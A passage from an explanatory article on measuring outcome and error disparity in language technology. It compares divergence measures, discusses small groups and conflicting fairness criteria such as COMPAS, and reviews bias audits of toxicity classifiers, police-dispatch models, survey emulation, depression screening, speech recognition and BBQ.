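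All these figures depend on the ideal. Suppose the evaluator examines the site's history and concludes that 18% of the second group's comments should be flagged. The KL divergence and G for that group both fall to zero, even though the model still flags the same 180 comments. If the evaluator makes 18% the ideal for both groups, the disparity is now in the first group, whose G is about 50. These measures don't account for errors, so they can't show whether the model flagged the right 180 comments.

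Sometimes the ideal is only that both groups have the same rate, whatever that rate is. The evaluator then compares the groups with each other, using their pooled rate of 14% as the expected rate for both. This gives a G of about 26.9, against the same threshold of 3.84. This G is lower than 58.9 because both rates are now noisy estimates.

### Other divergences

Other common measures give different values for the same gap. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of predictions that would have to change for the model to match the ideal. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

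| Measure | Second group | Symmetric | Range | Effect of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0.0295 | no | 0 to infinity | infinite if the model gives an outcome whose ideal share is zero |
| JSD | 0.0067 | yes | 0 to 0.693 | stays finite |
| Total variation | 0.080 | yes | 0 to 1 | stays finite |
| L2 distance | 0.113 | yes | 0 to 1.414 | stays finite |

Zeros matter most when there are many categories. If a model never recommends one of 22 types of job, KL(Q ‖ P) is still finite, but KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite. People often avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, but the result then depends partly on the constant.

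The name JSD is also used for scores on different scales. In the example, JSD is 0.0067 with natural logarithms and 0.0097 with logarithms to base 2. The square root of the natural-log value, which many papers call the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.082. A reader who compares scores from two papers without checking the scale can be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

The measures can also rank models differently. A classifier that flags 2% of comments and one that flags 18% have the same total variation distance from the 10% ideal. The KL divergence from the ideal is 0.051 for the first classifier and 0.029 for the second, because KL depends on ratios, and 2% is a fifth of 10% while 18% is less than twice 10%.

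None of the four measures shows the direction of a gap. In *IndiCASA* (2025), Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues had language models complete sentences about Indian social groups, with an even split between stereotypes and their opposites as the ideal. Their bias score adds up the absolute differences from 50% and multiplies by 100, which makes it 200 times the total variation. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 10.7 for gender and 8.6 for religion. These scores are similar, but stereotypes made up more than half of the completions for religion (54.2%) and less than half for gender (44.6%). *IndiCASA* reports these shares beside the scores, as anyone using such a score should. The scores given here come from the paper's table, where they follow from the formula, and differ from those in its running text.

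For an outcome with two categories, the signed difference in percentage points is probably the best main figure to report. "Eight points too many" is easier to judge than 0.0295 nats. Divergences become more useful with more categories, because there is no longer a single difference to report.

### Continuous attributes, small groups and guessed attributes

If the attribute is age, the evaluator needs the flag rate at every age, but a sample will rarely have enough comments from writers of each exact age. The evaluator can group the ages, but this can hide a disparity. Suppose the writers' ages are evenly spread from 20 to 70, and a model's flag rate falls steadily from 14% at age 20 to 6% at age 45, then climbs steadily back to 14% at age 70. If the evaluator splits the writers at 45, both halves have a rate of 10% and the model seems to match the ideal. A straight line fitted to the rates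 would also miss the disparity, because it would be flat, but a flexible curve would reveal it. The evaluator can then use the curve to calculate the divergence at each age and average the results, weighting each age by its share of the target population.

Small groups make divergences look too large. A divergence can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel out as they would in a signed difference. Even if a model matches the ideal perfectly, the KL divergence measured on N comments with k possible outcomes will average roughly (k − 1) / 2N. With two outcomes and 50 comments, that is 0.01, about a third of the 0.0295 in the example.

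*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common ways of summarising the differences between groups in one figure count the noise in each group's rate as disparity. The effect is worst when there are many groups and some are small. Leaving out the small groups reduces the noise but removes people who may already be marginalised. The paper offers a corrected estimate, but also shows that the bootstrap, the usual method of putting an interval around the estimate by recalculating it on random resamples of the data, adds new noise and works very poorly.

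*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives a confidence interval for the difference between two groups from a small annotated sample. The interval widens as the sample shrinks, which shows how little 50 comments can establish. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that ignoring this uncertainty leads to false alarms in small groups and missed harms in large ones, where even a small disparity can be real. Combining attributes increases the uncertainty, since even a large dataset may contain few older women of a particular religion.

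Evaluators often have to guess the attribute from a name or a dialect, and wrong guesses can distort the measured gap. Suppose the evaluator of the toxicity classifier randomly assigns 20% of each group's comments to the other group. The measured rates become 11.6% and 16.4%, so the measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 4.8 more precise. If the wrong guesses are related to the predictions, the measured gap can also grow. For example, a dialect detector might recognise only the members of the second group who use the most dialect, and the classifier might flag those people's comments most often.

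*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated this problem with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. Larger samples reduced the sampling error but left the error from guessing unchanged. Sampling error was still larger than the error from guessing in most simulated cases, except where the guesses were strongly related to the outcome. For groups that make up less than 1% of a sample, sampling error is likely to be the bigger problem.

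### Studies that use equal shares as the ideal

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues asked five models from the Llama family to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. The 300,000 prompts varied the friend's pronouns (four sets, including non-binary ones), the country the friend might have to return to (one of 25), and the language (English, Spanish or German). Another model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories, and people agreed with its choice for 87.6% of a sample of 250 job titles. The study took equal shares as the ideal and measured disparity with the L2 distance and JSD.

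Llama3-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, came closest to equal shares in every condition. Latxa, a Llama 2 model with further training on Basque, did much worse, with scores up to four times those of Llama 2 when the friend was living in the United States. Some models looked fairly even when measured by gender or country alone, but not by both together. They steered women from Costa Rica or Morocco towards low-status work and men from Western countries towards high-status work.

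The ideal is that a model suggests the same mix of jobs whatever the pronoun. Outcome disparity between genders therefore depends on whether the gender ratio is the same in every job category, not on how evenly the model spreads its suggestions over the categories. Latxa spread its suggestions over the 22 categories more evenly than Llama3-Instruct, but some of its categories contained almost no women. Llama3-Instruct favoured some categories heavily but kept the same gender ratio in all of them.

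Llama3-Instruct's true lead is probably smaller than the gap in scores. When prompted in English, it produced 281,124 job suggestions, compared with 7,837 from Llama 3, which often failed to name a job. The JSD that arises by chance is inversely proportional to sample size, so even if both models had been perfectly even, Llama 3's would have been about 36 times as high. Llama3-Instruct also did better on significance tests, so the difference is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

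Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between the L2 distance and JSD, and take it as confirmation that their results are reliable. The correlation shows that the choice between these two measures hardly matters, but it can't support the choice of equal shares as the ideal, because both measure distance from that ideal. In discussing that ideal elsewhere, they acknowledge that a society may not need as many architects as teachers, and that the best answer to the prompt may be to ask what the friend is qualified to do.

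The ideal is more problematic in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), by Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues. They tested four vision-language models, which score how well an image fits a text. For each of 33 roles in health care, they used a prompt such as "Photo of a dentist" and took the 100 best-matching faces from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs designed for demographic balance. They then used the JSD to measure how far those faces departed from equal shares by gender, age group and race.

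Men made up 4% of the nurses and 91% of the ambulance drivers on average across the models. One model returned more Indian faces than faces of any other group for 28 of the 33 roles. Averaging can hide disparities within individual models. Dermatologists were 49% male on average, but the four models' shares were 78%, 24%, 81% and 13%. The JSD between the average and an even split is practically zero, while the individual models' JSDs range from 0.037 to 0.083. Calculating each model's divergence before averaging keeps these disparities visible.

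Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that age bias is the dominant kind because its scores are the highest, but the scores aren't directly comparable. JSD can reach 0.693 in general, but its maximum is lower when the ideal is equal shares, and it depends on the number of categories. If all 100 faces fall into one category, the score is 0.216 for two genders, 0.318 for three age groups and 0.478 for seven races. Age bias would probably still score highest for most roles after adjusting for these maximums, since about 80% of the faces were of adults between 20 and 49. But most of the measured age bias comes from using an unrealistic ideal. The age groups were 0–19, 20–49 and 50 or over, so equal shares would mean that a third of all surgeons were under 20.

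### An audit of police dispatch

An evaluator can also measure disparity without population figures by writing two versions of a text that differ only in a demographic detail. The ideal is that the model treats them alike. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and assigned each call a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate response by specialists).

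The test used 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin Chinese, five pairs each for religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion and race pairs, one version included a detail that the other left out, such as a hijab or a description of the suspect as a Black man. In the gender pairs, one version had a woman and the other a man. Each model classified each version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 outputs across all models. The measure of disparity was the signed difference between the two versions' mean priorities.

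Almost all the bias appeared in ambiguous calls. Six pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and their average absolute shift was 0.015 of a priority level. The other nine described situations where the right priority is open to judgement, such as loitering or an abandoned bag, and their average absolute shift was 0.207. All 34 cases with a shift of at least half a level came from these nine pairs, so an audit that tested only clear emergencies would have missed them.

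The shifts in priority went in both directions, which a divergence would have hidden because it has no sign. When a man who left a backpack at a subway station appeared to be Muslim, the models raised the priority by 0.385 in English, on average. When a man loitering near a monument appeared to be Muslim, they lowered it by 0.233, mainly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 1.667 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. When a caller being followed at night described the follower as a Black man, the models lowered the priority by 0.220 in English. Simple stereotyping doesn't easily explain all of these shifts. The models may be overcorrecting in some situations, but the data aren't enough to tell.

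Averaging over languages would also have hidden that the mean shift for gender was larger in Mandarin (0.154, compared with 0.079 in English), while the mean shift for race was larger in English (0.109, compared with 0.055 in Mandarin). The overall mean shift was similar in the two languages, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin.

The design has some weaknesses. A call that mentions a Black man also contains a more specific description than a call that mentions only a man, so part of the shift may come from the extra detail. A third version with a white man would have separated the effect of race from the effect of detail. For the 30 repetitions, Guey and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time and varied only the caller's opening and closing phrases, using ten pairs. Each set of 30 therefore contains about ten different prompts, and treating it as 30 independent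 observations in statistical tests overstates the certainty of the results. The design also misses changes in probability that leave the most likely answer the same, such as a cue that reduces a model's probability of choosing level 4 from 95% to 70%. This doesn't matter for a dispatch system that runs with the same settings, because only the answer has consequences there.

### Comparisons with survey populations

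An evaluator can compare the distribution of a language model's answers to opinion questions with survey responses from real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models. They then compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the American public as a whole and in 60 groups within it.

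Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance over KL divergence and total variation because survey answers usually have an order. Suppose everyone in the survey answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the survey than one that always answers "not at all", but total variation is 1 for both. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how much probability has to move and how many steps it has to go, so on a four-point scale the first model is one step away and the second is three. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions. Dividing it by the largest possible distance puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

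On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as little as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to make the match worse, and the answers of one model trained this way, text-davinci-003, showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Santurkar and colleagues called their dataset a probe and warned against optimising models for it, since matching a population exactly could mean matching its racist views. They did not present the public's opinions as an ideal. A gap between a model and a survey becomes an outcome disparity only when somebody adopts the survey as P for a particular use, such as simulating respondents.

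Later work has found that the result depends heavily on how the evaluator estimates Q. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In emulation, the model repeatedly answers in its own words as a member of the public, and another model sorts the answers into the survey's categories. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each answer. The paper also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. The figures are average total variation from the survey, so lower is better.

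| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The last row is a baseline that shows how well one can do with no knowledge. The assistant models do much worse than this baseline by emulation, but they do better than their base versions by estimation. The assistants also exaggerate the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrink them to about 70%. The survey dates from 2019 and the models' training texts run into the 2020s, so some of the distance may reflect real changes of opinion.

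*Speak vs. Know* (2026) draws a similar distinction, between the percentages a model states and the probabilities it assigns to the answers. The stated percentages match the distribution of human opinion more closely, but the probabilities show what the model would reply, and the two can differ on which answer is most likely. For predictive bias, the evaluator should measure whatever the application uses. A company that asks a model for poll estimates needs the stated percentages. If the model will chat with the public, its knowledge of public opinion is irrelevant, and the evaluator should sample its replies.

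Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals to answer. Santurkar and colleagues excluded them and compared refusal rates separately, because "refused" has no place on an ordered scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes refusals when it calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance, then averages the result with the Wasserstein distance. A model that often declines to answer could score well under one method and badly under the other.

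Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison beyond the United States. One, *Mind the Gap* by Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, with JSD and the related Hellinger distance as measures. The reference was each national population, with survey responses weighted to correct for Pew's sampling. The models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but did badly on religion, especially for religious minorities. Asking in a local language reduced the gaps but did not close them.

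Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used much narrower groups. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and asked three models to answer as a member of each group. The comparison rests on a single question, how important God is in the person's life, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10. Bielik, a Polish model, chose 5 in 90% of its responses for this group, and the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the men's was 0.365 on the scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, did worst on the Chinese population, with a distance of 0.436.

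Czolgowski and Iyasele treat small groups more carefully than most. They dropped the nine of 72 possible groups that had fewer than ten respondents and calculated bootstrap intervals for the rest. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 for those with more than 300 people. They ranked groups by the lower end of the interval to find those a model represented worst, so that noise alone could not put a group at the top of the list. The intervals are still somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the model's 100 answers per group as exact.

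All these comparisons treat each question separately. A model could match the survey on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people seldom do, for instance by pairing strict views on abortion with the view that God is unimportant. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) checks for this by comparing the correlations between answers. But it drew 500 responses to each question independently, so no simulated person answered two questions, and it could calculate the correlations only from group averages.

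## Measuring error disparity

To measure error disparity, an evaluator needs a correct label for every text in the sample. If 1 stands for "toxic" and 0 for "harmless", a group's error rate is the average of the error ε = |Y − Ŷ| over its comments, where Y is the correct label and Ŷ is the predicted label.

Shah and colleagues also write the condition in a form that compares two values of the attribute directly:

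Q(ε | Aᵢ) ≁ Q(ε | Aⱼ)

This is clearer than the form with "Uniform" on the right-hand side. Taken literally, a uniform distribution over ε would make right and wrong answers equally likely, so the ideal classifier would be wrong half the time. The evaluator should compare error rates, not error counts, because the same classifier will make about ten times as many errors on a group that writes ten times as many comments.

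### False flags and missed comments

In the website example, the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments from group 1 and 180 of 1,000 from group 2. Suppose 100 comments in each group are really toxic, and the evaluator now has the labels to check each flag.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Harmless and left alone | 880 | 810 |
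| Error rate (all mistakes / all comments) | 4% | 10% |
| False positive rate (false flags / harmless comments) | 2.2% | 10% |
| Miss rate (missed / toxic comments) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision (correct flags / all flags) | 80% | 50% |

The classifier clearly shows an error disparity. With the pooled error rate of 7% as the expected rate for both groups, the G-test gives 28.5, against a threshold of 3.84. Which group fares worse depends on the type of error, so the classifier is not simply worse for group 2. A harmless comment from group 2 is more than four times as likely to be flagged as one from group 1, while a toxic comment from group 1 is twice as likely to be missed.

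The error rate doesn't show the direction of errors because taking the absolute value removes the sign. In a toxicity filter, a false flag is 0 − 1 and a missed toxic comment is 1 − 0, and both count as 1. If the filter removes 40 harmless comments by one group and misses 40 toxic comments by another group of the same size, the two error rates are equal, even though only the first group lost comments it had a right to post. Likewise, a model that predicts every woman's income 5,000 dollars too low and every man's 5,000 dollars too high has the same ε for everyone.

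An evaluator who has measured both disparities can work out how many errors are false flags and how many are misses, provided the ideal flag rate equals the true rate of toxic comments. The number of flags above the ideal is the false flags minus the misses, and the number of errors is the false flags plus the misses. For group 2 these are 80 and 100, so there are 90 false flags and 10 misses. Reporting the two rates separately is simpler, and which rate matters more depends on the harm. False flags harm the people who wrote the comments, while misses harm the people the comments attack.

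Measuring false positive and miss rates separately requires a larger sample, because each rate is calculated from only some of the comments. The G-test gives 51 for the difference in false positive rates, calculated from 900 harmless comments per group. It gives only 4.0, barely over the threshold, for the difference in miss rates, calculated from 100 toxic comments per group. Because only one in ten comments is toxic, an evaluator who cares about misses may have to label thousands more comments.

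As with the review classifiers, either disparity can occur without the other. These two variations change only group 2, so group 1 still has 100 flags and an error rate of 4%.

| Variation | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | All flags | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error disparity only | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 12% |
| Outcome disparity only | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 | 4% |

The classifier with 60 false flags meets the ideal flag rate of 10%, but most of its flags are wrong. The classifier with 40 false flags has the same error rate in both groups, but its false positive rate in group 2 is 4.4%, twice the rate in group 1.

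### When the ideal contradicts the labels

The definition uses Y for two things. In outcome disparity, P(Y | A) is the ideal distribution. In error disparity, Y is the label on each comment, in practice the one the annotators recorded. This makes no difference as long as the recorded labels follow the ideal distribution, as they did above.

Suppose instead that the annotators marked 10% of group 1's comments and 18% of group 2's as toxic, while the evaluator keeps 10% as the ideal for both. Out of every 1,000 comments from group 2, the annotators marked 180 as toxic, but a classifier that meets the ideal flags only 100, so it must leave at least 80 of the marked comments unflagged. In group 1, it can meet the ideal and still agree with the annotators on every comment. Measured against the annotators' labels, a classifier that meets the ideal with as few disagreements as possible has an error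 rate of 0% in group 1 and 8% in group 2, and so has an error disparity.

A developer could remove this disparity by adding mistakes to group 1, though this would help nobody. With 40 false flags and 40 misses, group 1 would still have 100 flags, both error rates would be 8%, and the model would have no predictive bias by the definition.

The evaluator should decide whether the 18% is accurate. If the annotators misread the group's dialect, their labels are wrong, and the evaluator should measure error against corrected labels. If the group's comments really are toxic more often, the 8% results from the chosen ideal, and the evaluator should report it that way. Shah and colleagues introduce Y as the "true" value of an outcome, and their quotation marks allow either reading. A report on error disparity should therefore include who produced the labels and whether the evaluator believes they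 are accurate.

### Rates that cannot all be equal

When an evaluator splits errors by type, a system can also appear fair by one measure and unfair by another, and relabelling does not remove this conflict. It became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Both sides cited accurate figures. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because the same share of the people who received it in each group went on to reoffend.

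Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Four quantities that describe any yes-or-no classifier obey this equation within each group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the miss rate, PPV the precision, and p the base rate, meaning the share of people for whom the true answer is yes. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, only p differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a classifier with 100% precision, which makes no false positives in either group.

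Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The first factor in the equation is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal for the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because the program also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended.

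Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of 0.3, 30% are in fact positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are in fact positive get the same average score in both groups.
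- Balance for the negative class: people who are in fact negative get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of the conditions require nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

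These results don't excuse the classifier in the toxic comment example. Both groups there have a base rate of 10%, so nothing prevents equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal miss rates, and the developer can fairly be asked to fix all three. If 10% and 18% are the true rates, the developer has to choose:

| Equal in both groups | Group 1 | Group 2 | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and miss rate (20%) | false positive rate 2.2% | false positive rate 4.4% | 4.0% and 7.2% |
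| False positive rate (2.2%) and miss rate (20%) | precision 80% | precision 89% | 4.0% and 5.4% |

Shah and colleagues ask for a uniform overall error rate, which neither choice provides. Their demand is weaker than equal rates for each type of error, and neither theorem rules it out. But a uniform overall rate can hide differences in each type of error. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had more false positives and fewer false negatives, so the two differences partly cancel in the overall error rate.

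The COMPAS dispute shows that whether people call a model unbiased depends largely on the measure they have in mind. Chouldechova notes that in educational and psychological testing, an instrument is "free from predictive bias" if it is calibrated. COMPAS roughly meets that standard. Reporting the base rates and all the error rates for each group lets readers apply their own criterion.

### Taggers and the age of writers

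Hovy and Søgaard documented the first well-known case of error disparity in NLP in *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* (2015). They tested English and German part-of-speech taggers trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. The newspapers' readers were on average 55 and 47 years old, respectively, and the articles were more than 20 years old. For test data, they used online reviews by people under 35 and people over 45, and controlled for gender and region. In both languages the taggers were more accurate on the older group's reviews, and differences in vocabulary did not fully explain the gap.

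Part-of-speech tagging suits this kind of measurement because whether a word is a noun or a verb hardly depends on anyone's view of the writer. The labels are therefore less disputable than toxicity labels, and there is no separate ideal from which they could differ. The age groups are a weaker point. Shah and colleagues expect errors to increase the further a writer is from the typical *Wall Street Journal* author, so a tagger should also do worse on people of 85. With only two groups, and nobody between 35 and 45, we can tell that taggers do worse on younger writers but not how errors change with age.

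### Depression screening

The difference between the two types of error is especially important in medicine, where a missed illness and a false alarm have very different consequences. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested whether models could detect depression from transcripts of clinical interviews. The labels came from a standard questionnaire, according to which 23 of the 85 women and 19 of the 101 men in the comparison by gender had depression.

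Junias and colleagues trained one small model, Mental-RoBERTa, further on these interviews. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, is a now-dated general-purpose model that received one to five labelled interviews as examples in its prompt. Some prompts also included an instruction to treat people equally whatever their gender or race.

Junias and colleagues scored fairness as 1 minus the difference in recall between the groups. Recall is the share of people with depression whom the model identifies. They call this measure equalised odds, but equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. Equal recall alone is usually called equal opportunity. The false positive rates below follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of people without depression whom the model correctly identifies.

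| Model | Recall, men / women | False positive rate, men / women | Published fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa, before any correction | 39% / 53% | 5% / 8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 74% / 81% | 36% / 23% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples and fairness instructions | 76% / 76% | 38% / 22% | 1.00 |

The model in the last row has a perfect fairness score, yet it wrongly diagnoses 38% of the healthy men and 22% of the healthy women with depression. The difference in base rates can't justify this gap. Depression was less common among the men, so by Chouldechova's equation, equal precision and recall would require a lower false positive rate for men, but theirs was higher. Precision was 36% for men and 66% for women, so about two in three of the men the model flagged did not have depression. Junias and colleagues publish the precision figures and acknowledge that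 disparities persist in measures other than recall, but a reader who looks only at the fairness score would miss these disparities.

The results by race show that a model can greatly reduce error disparity and still be unusable in a clinic. Before any correction, Mental-RoBERTa found 71% of the white participants with depression, 46% of the African American ones and none of the Hispanic ones. Junias and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on differences between the groups. Recall rose to at least 98% in every group, and the fairness scores rose to at least 0.98. But balanced accuracy fell to about 57%, which means that the model diagnosed depression in roughly 84% of the people without it, whatever their race.

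The figures for Hispanic participants are also based on very few people, since only three of them had depression. The original model missed all three, and one correct answer would have raised its recall from 0% to 33%. An evaluator can't conclude much about Hispanic patients in general from three cases, but the result is a good reason to collect more data.

### Speech recognition

Researchers measure errors in transcripts with the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. They use it because ε = |Y − Ŷ| doesn't apply directly to a transcript, which is neither a number nor a category. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had about twice the word error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers. Averages over one attribute can understate the disparity. *This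 Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes later work in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured gaps in error rates between accents for 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used for their own tests. The gap in each set was the average word error rate for the accent with the highest rate, minus the rate for mainstream American or southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, although many people had expected larger models to close such gaps. In one of the two, the set with Irish speakers, the gap widened again in the latest releases.

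Progress was also less steady for minority accents. When a system did worse than an earlier one, the loss was larger on average for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight sets, though in two of them the difference could have been due to chance. In the worst case, a system that Meta released in 2023 had a word error rate 65 points higher than an earlier system on one minority accent. Metzger and colleagues point to the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports addressed accent diversity at all, so a developer could easily release a system without noticing the loss.

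The evidence that large gaps exist is strong, but the evidence that they aren't shrinking is weaker. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be at least about 0.5 in magnitude to be significant, so a moderate improvement could go undetected. The systems also come from different companies with different aims, and the Meta system was built to cover more than a thousand languages. Metzger and colleagues chose the worst-performing accent in each set, so their gaps describe the worst case rather than the typical one. Most of these speakers had learned English as a second language, so the results are weaker evidence about native dialects.

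Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, asked the narrower question of which dialect features cause the errors. They used five speech recognition systems and 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers to study two features. In consonant cluster reduction, a speaker drops the last consonant of a word like "test". With the null copula, a speaker leaves out "is" or "are", as in "She happy".

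The null copula had a larger effect on the word error rate of the whole utterance than consonant cluster reduction did. Consonant cluster reduction mostly caused errors in the word where it occurred, and raised the overall rate significantly in only one of the five systems. When both features occurred together, their effects added up but neither seemed to amplify the other, though Mojarad and Tang can't rule out a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained versions of a model had lower error rates overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

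The average error rate can fall while the penalty for speaking in a certain way stays the same, and an audit that reports one word error rate per group won't reveal this. The choice of Y also matters. If the human transcript has "She happy" and the system writes "She is happy", the word error rate is 50% (one mistake in two words), even though the meaning is the same. Someone dictating text messages may not mind the added word, but a linguist, or a court that needs a speaker's exact words, would.

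### Errors about people and errors for users

The difference between the people a text mentions and the people who use the system matters again for language models that answer questions. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models trained on 35 European languages, explicitly adopts both disparities from Shah and colleagues. But it defines error disparity as systematically larger error for "inputs with a specific attribute", whereas Shah and colleagues wrote of "individuals with a given user attribute".

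The change of wording suits the test the Center used, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each BBQ item describes a situation with people from two social groups and asks a question about them. For example, an item might describe a 70-year-old man and a 25-year-old man who applied for an office job, and ask which one is bad with computers. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". In the disambiguated version, an added sentence gives the answer, which may fit or contradict the stereotype.

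The Center calculates an accuracy and a difference score for each version:

- Ambiguous difference = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions
- Disambiguated difference = accuracy where the right answer fits the stereotype − accuracy where it contradicts the stereotype

| Salamandra model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Difference, ambiguous | Difference, disambiguated |
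|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 billion, trained to follow instructions | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion, trained to follow instructions | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The Center treats both differences as measures of error disparity, but only the disambiguated one compares error rates. The best model was right 92% of the time when the text contained the answer, and its accuracy was only two points lower when that answer went against the stereotype. The ambiguous difference measures which way a model's answers skew when it should have declined to answer, so it is closer to an outcome disparity, with an even split as the ideal. A score of zero can come from a model that always gives the right answer or from one that is always wrong and guesses at random, so it means little without the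 model's accuracy.

The smallest model almost never answered "unknown" and was right on only 54% of the questions whose answer was in the text, so its low difference of 0.02 mostly reflects guesswork. The Center also concludes that low scores from weak models don't show an absence of bias. The larger instructed model also almost never answered "unknown", but about 58% of its wrong answers on ambiguous questions followed the stereotype. On the Center's version for Spain, the model's difference on ambiguous questions was even higher, at 0.22.

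Whether these errors affect users or the people described in the text depends on the application. If a company uses the model to summarise job applications, a mistake harms the applicant, and BBQ measures something close to the relevant disparity. If members of the public chat with the model, a wrong answer about the 70-year-old man misleads whoever asked, who may be a 20-year-old student. BBQ doesn't vary who is asking, so it can't show whether older users or speakers of a regional dialect get more wrong answers than others. A model could have a difference score of zero and still misunderstand half of what these users write. Substituting "inputs" for "individuals" reasonably extends the definition, but the result shouldn't replace a test of how well the model works for different people.

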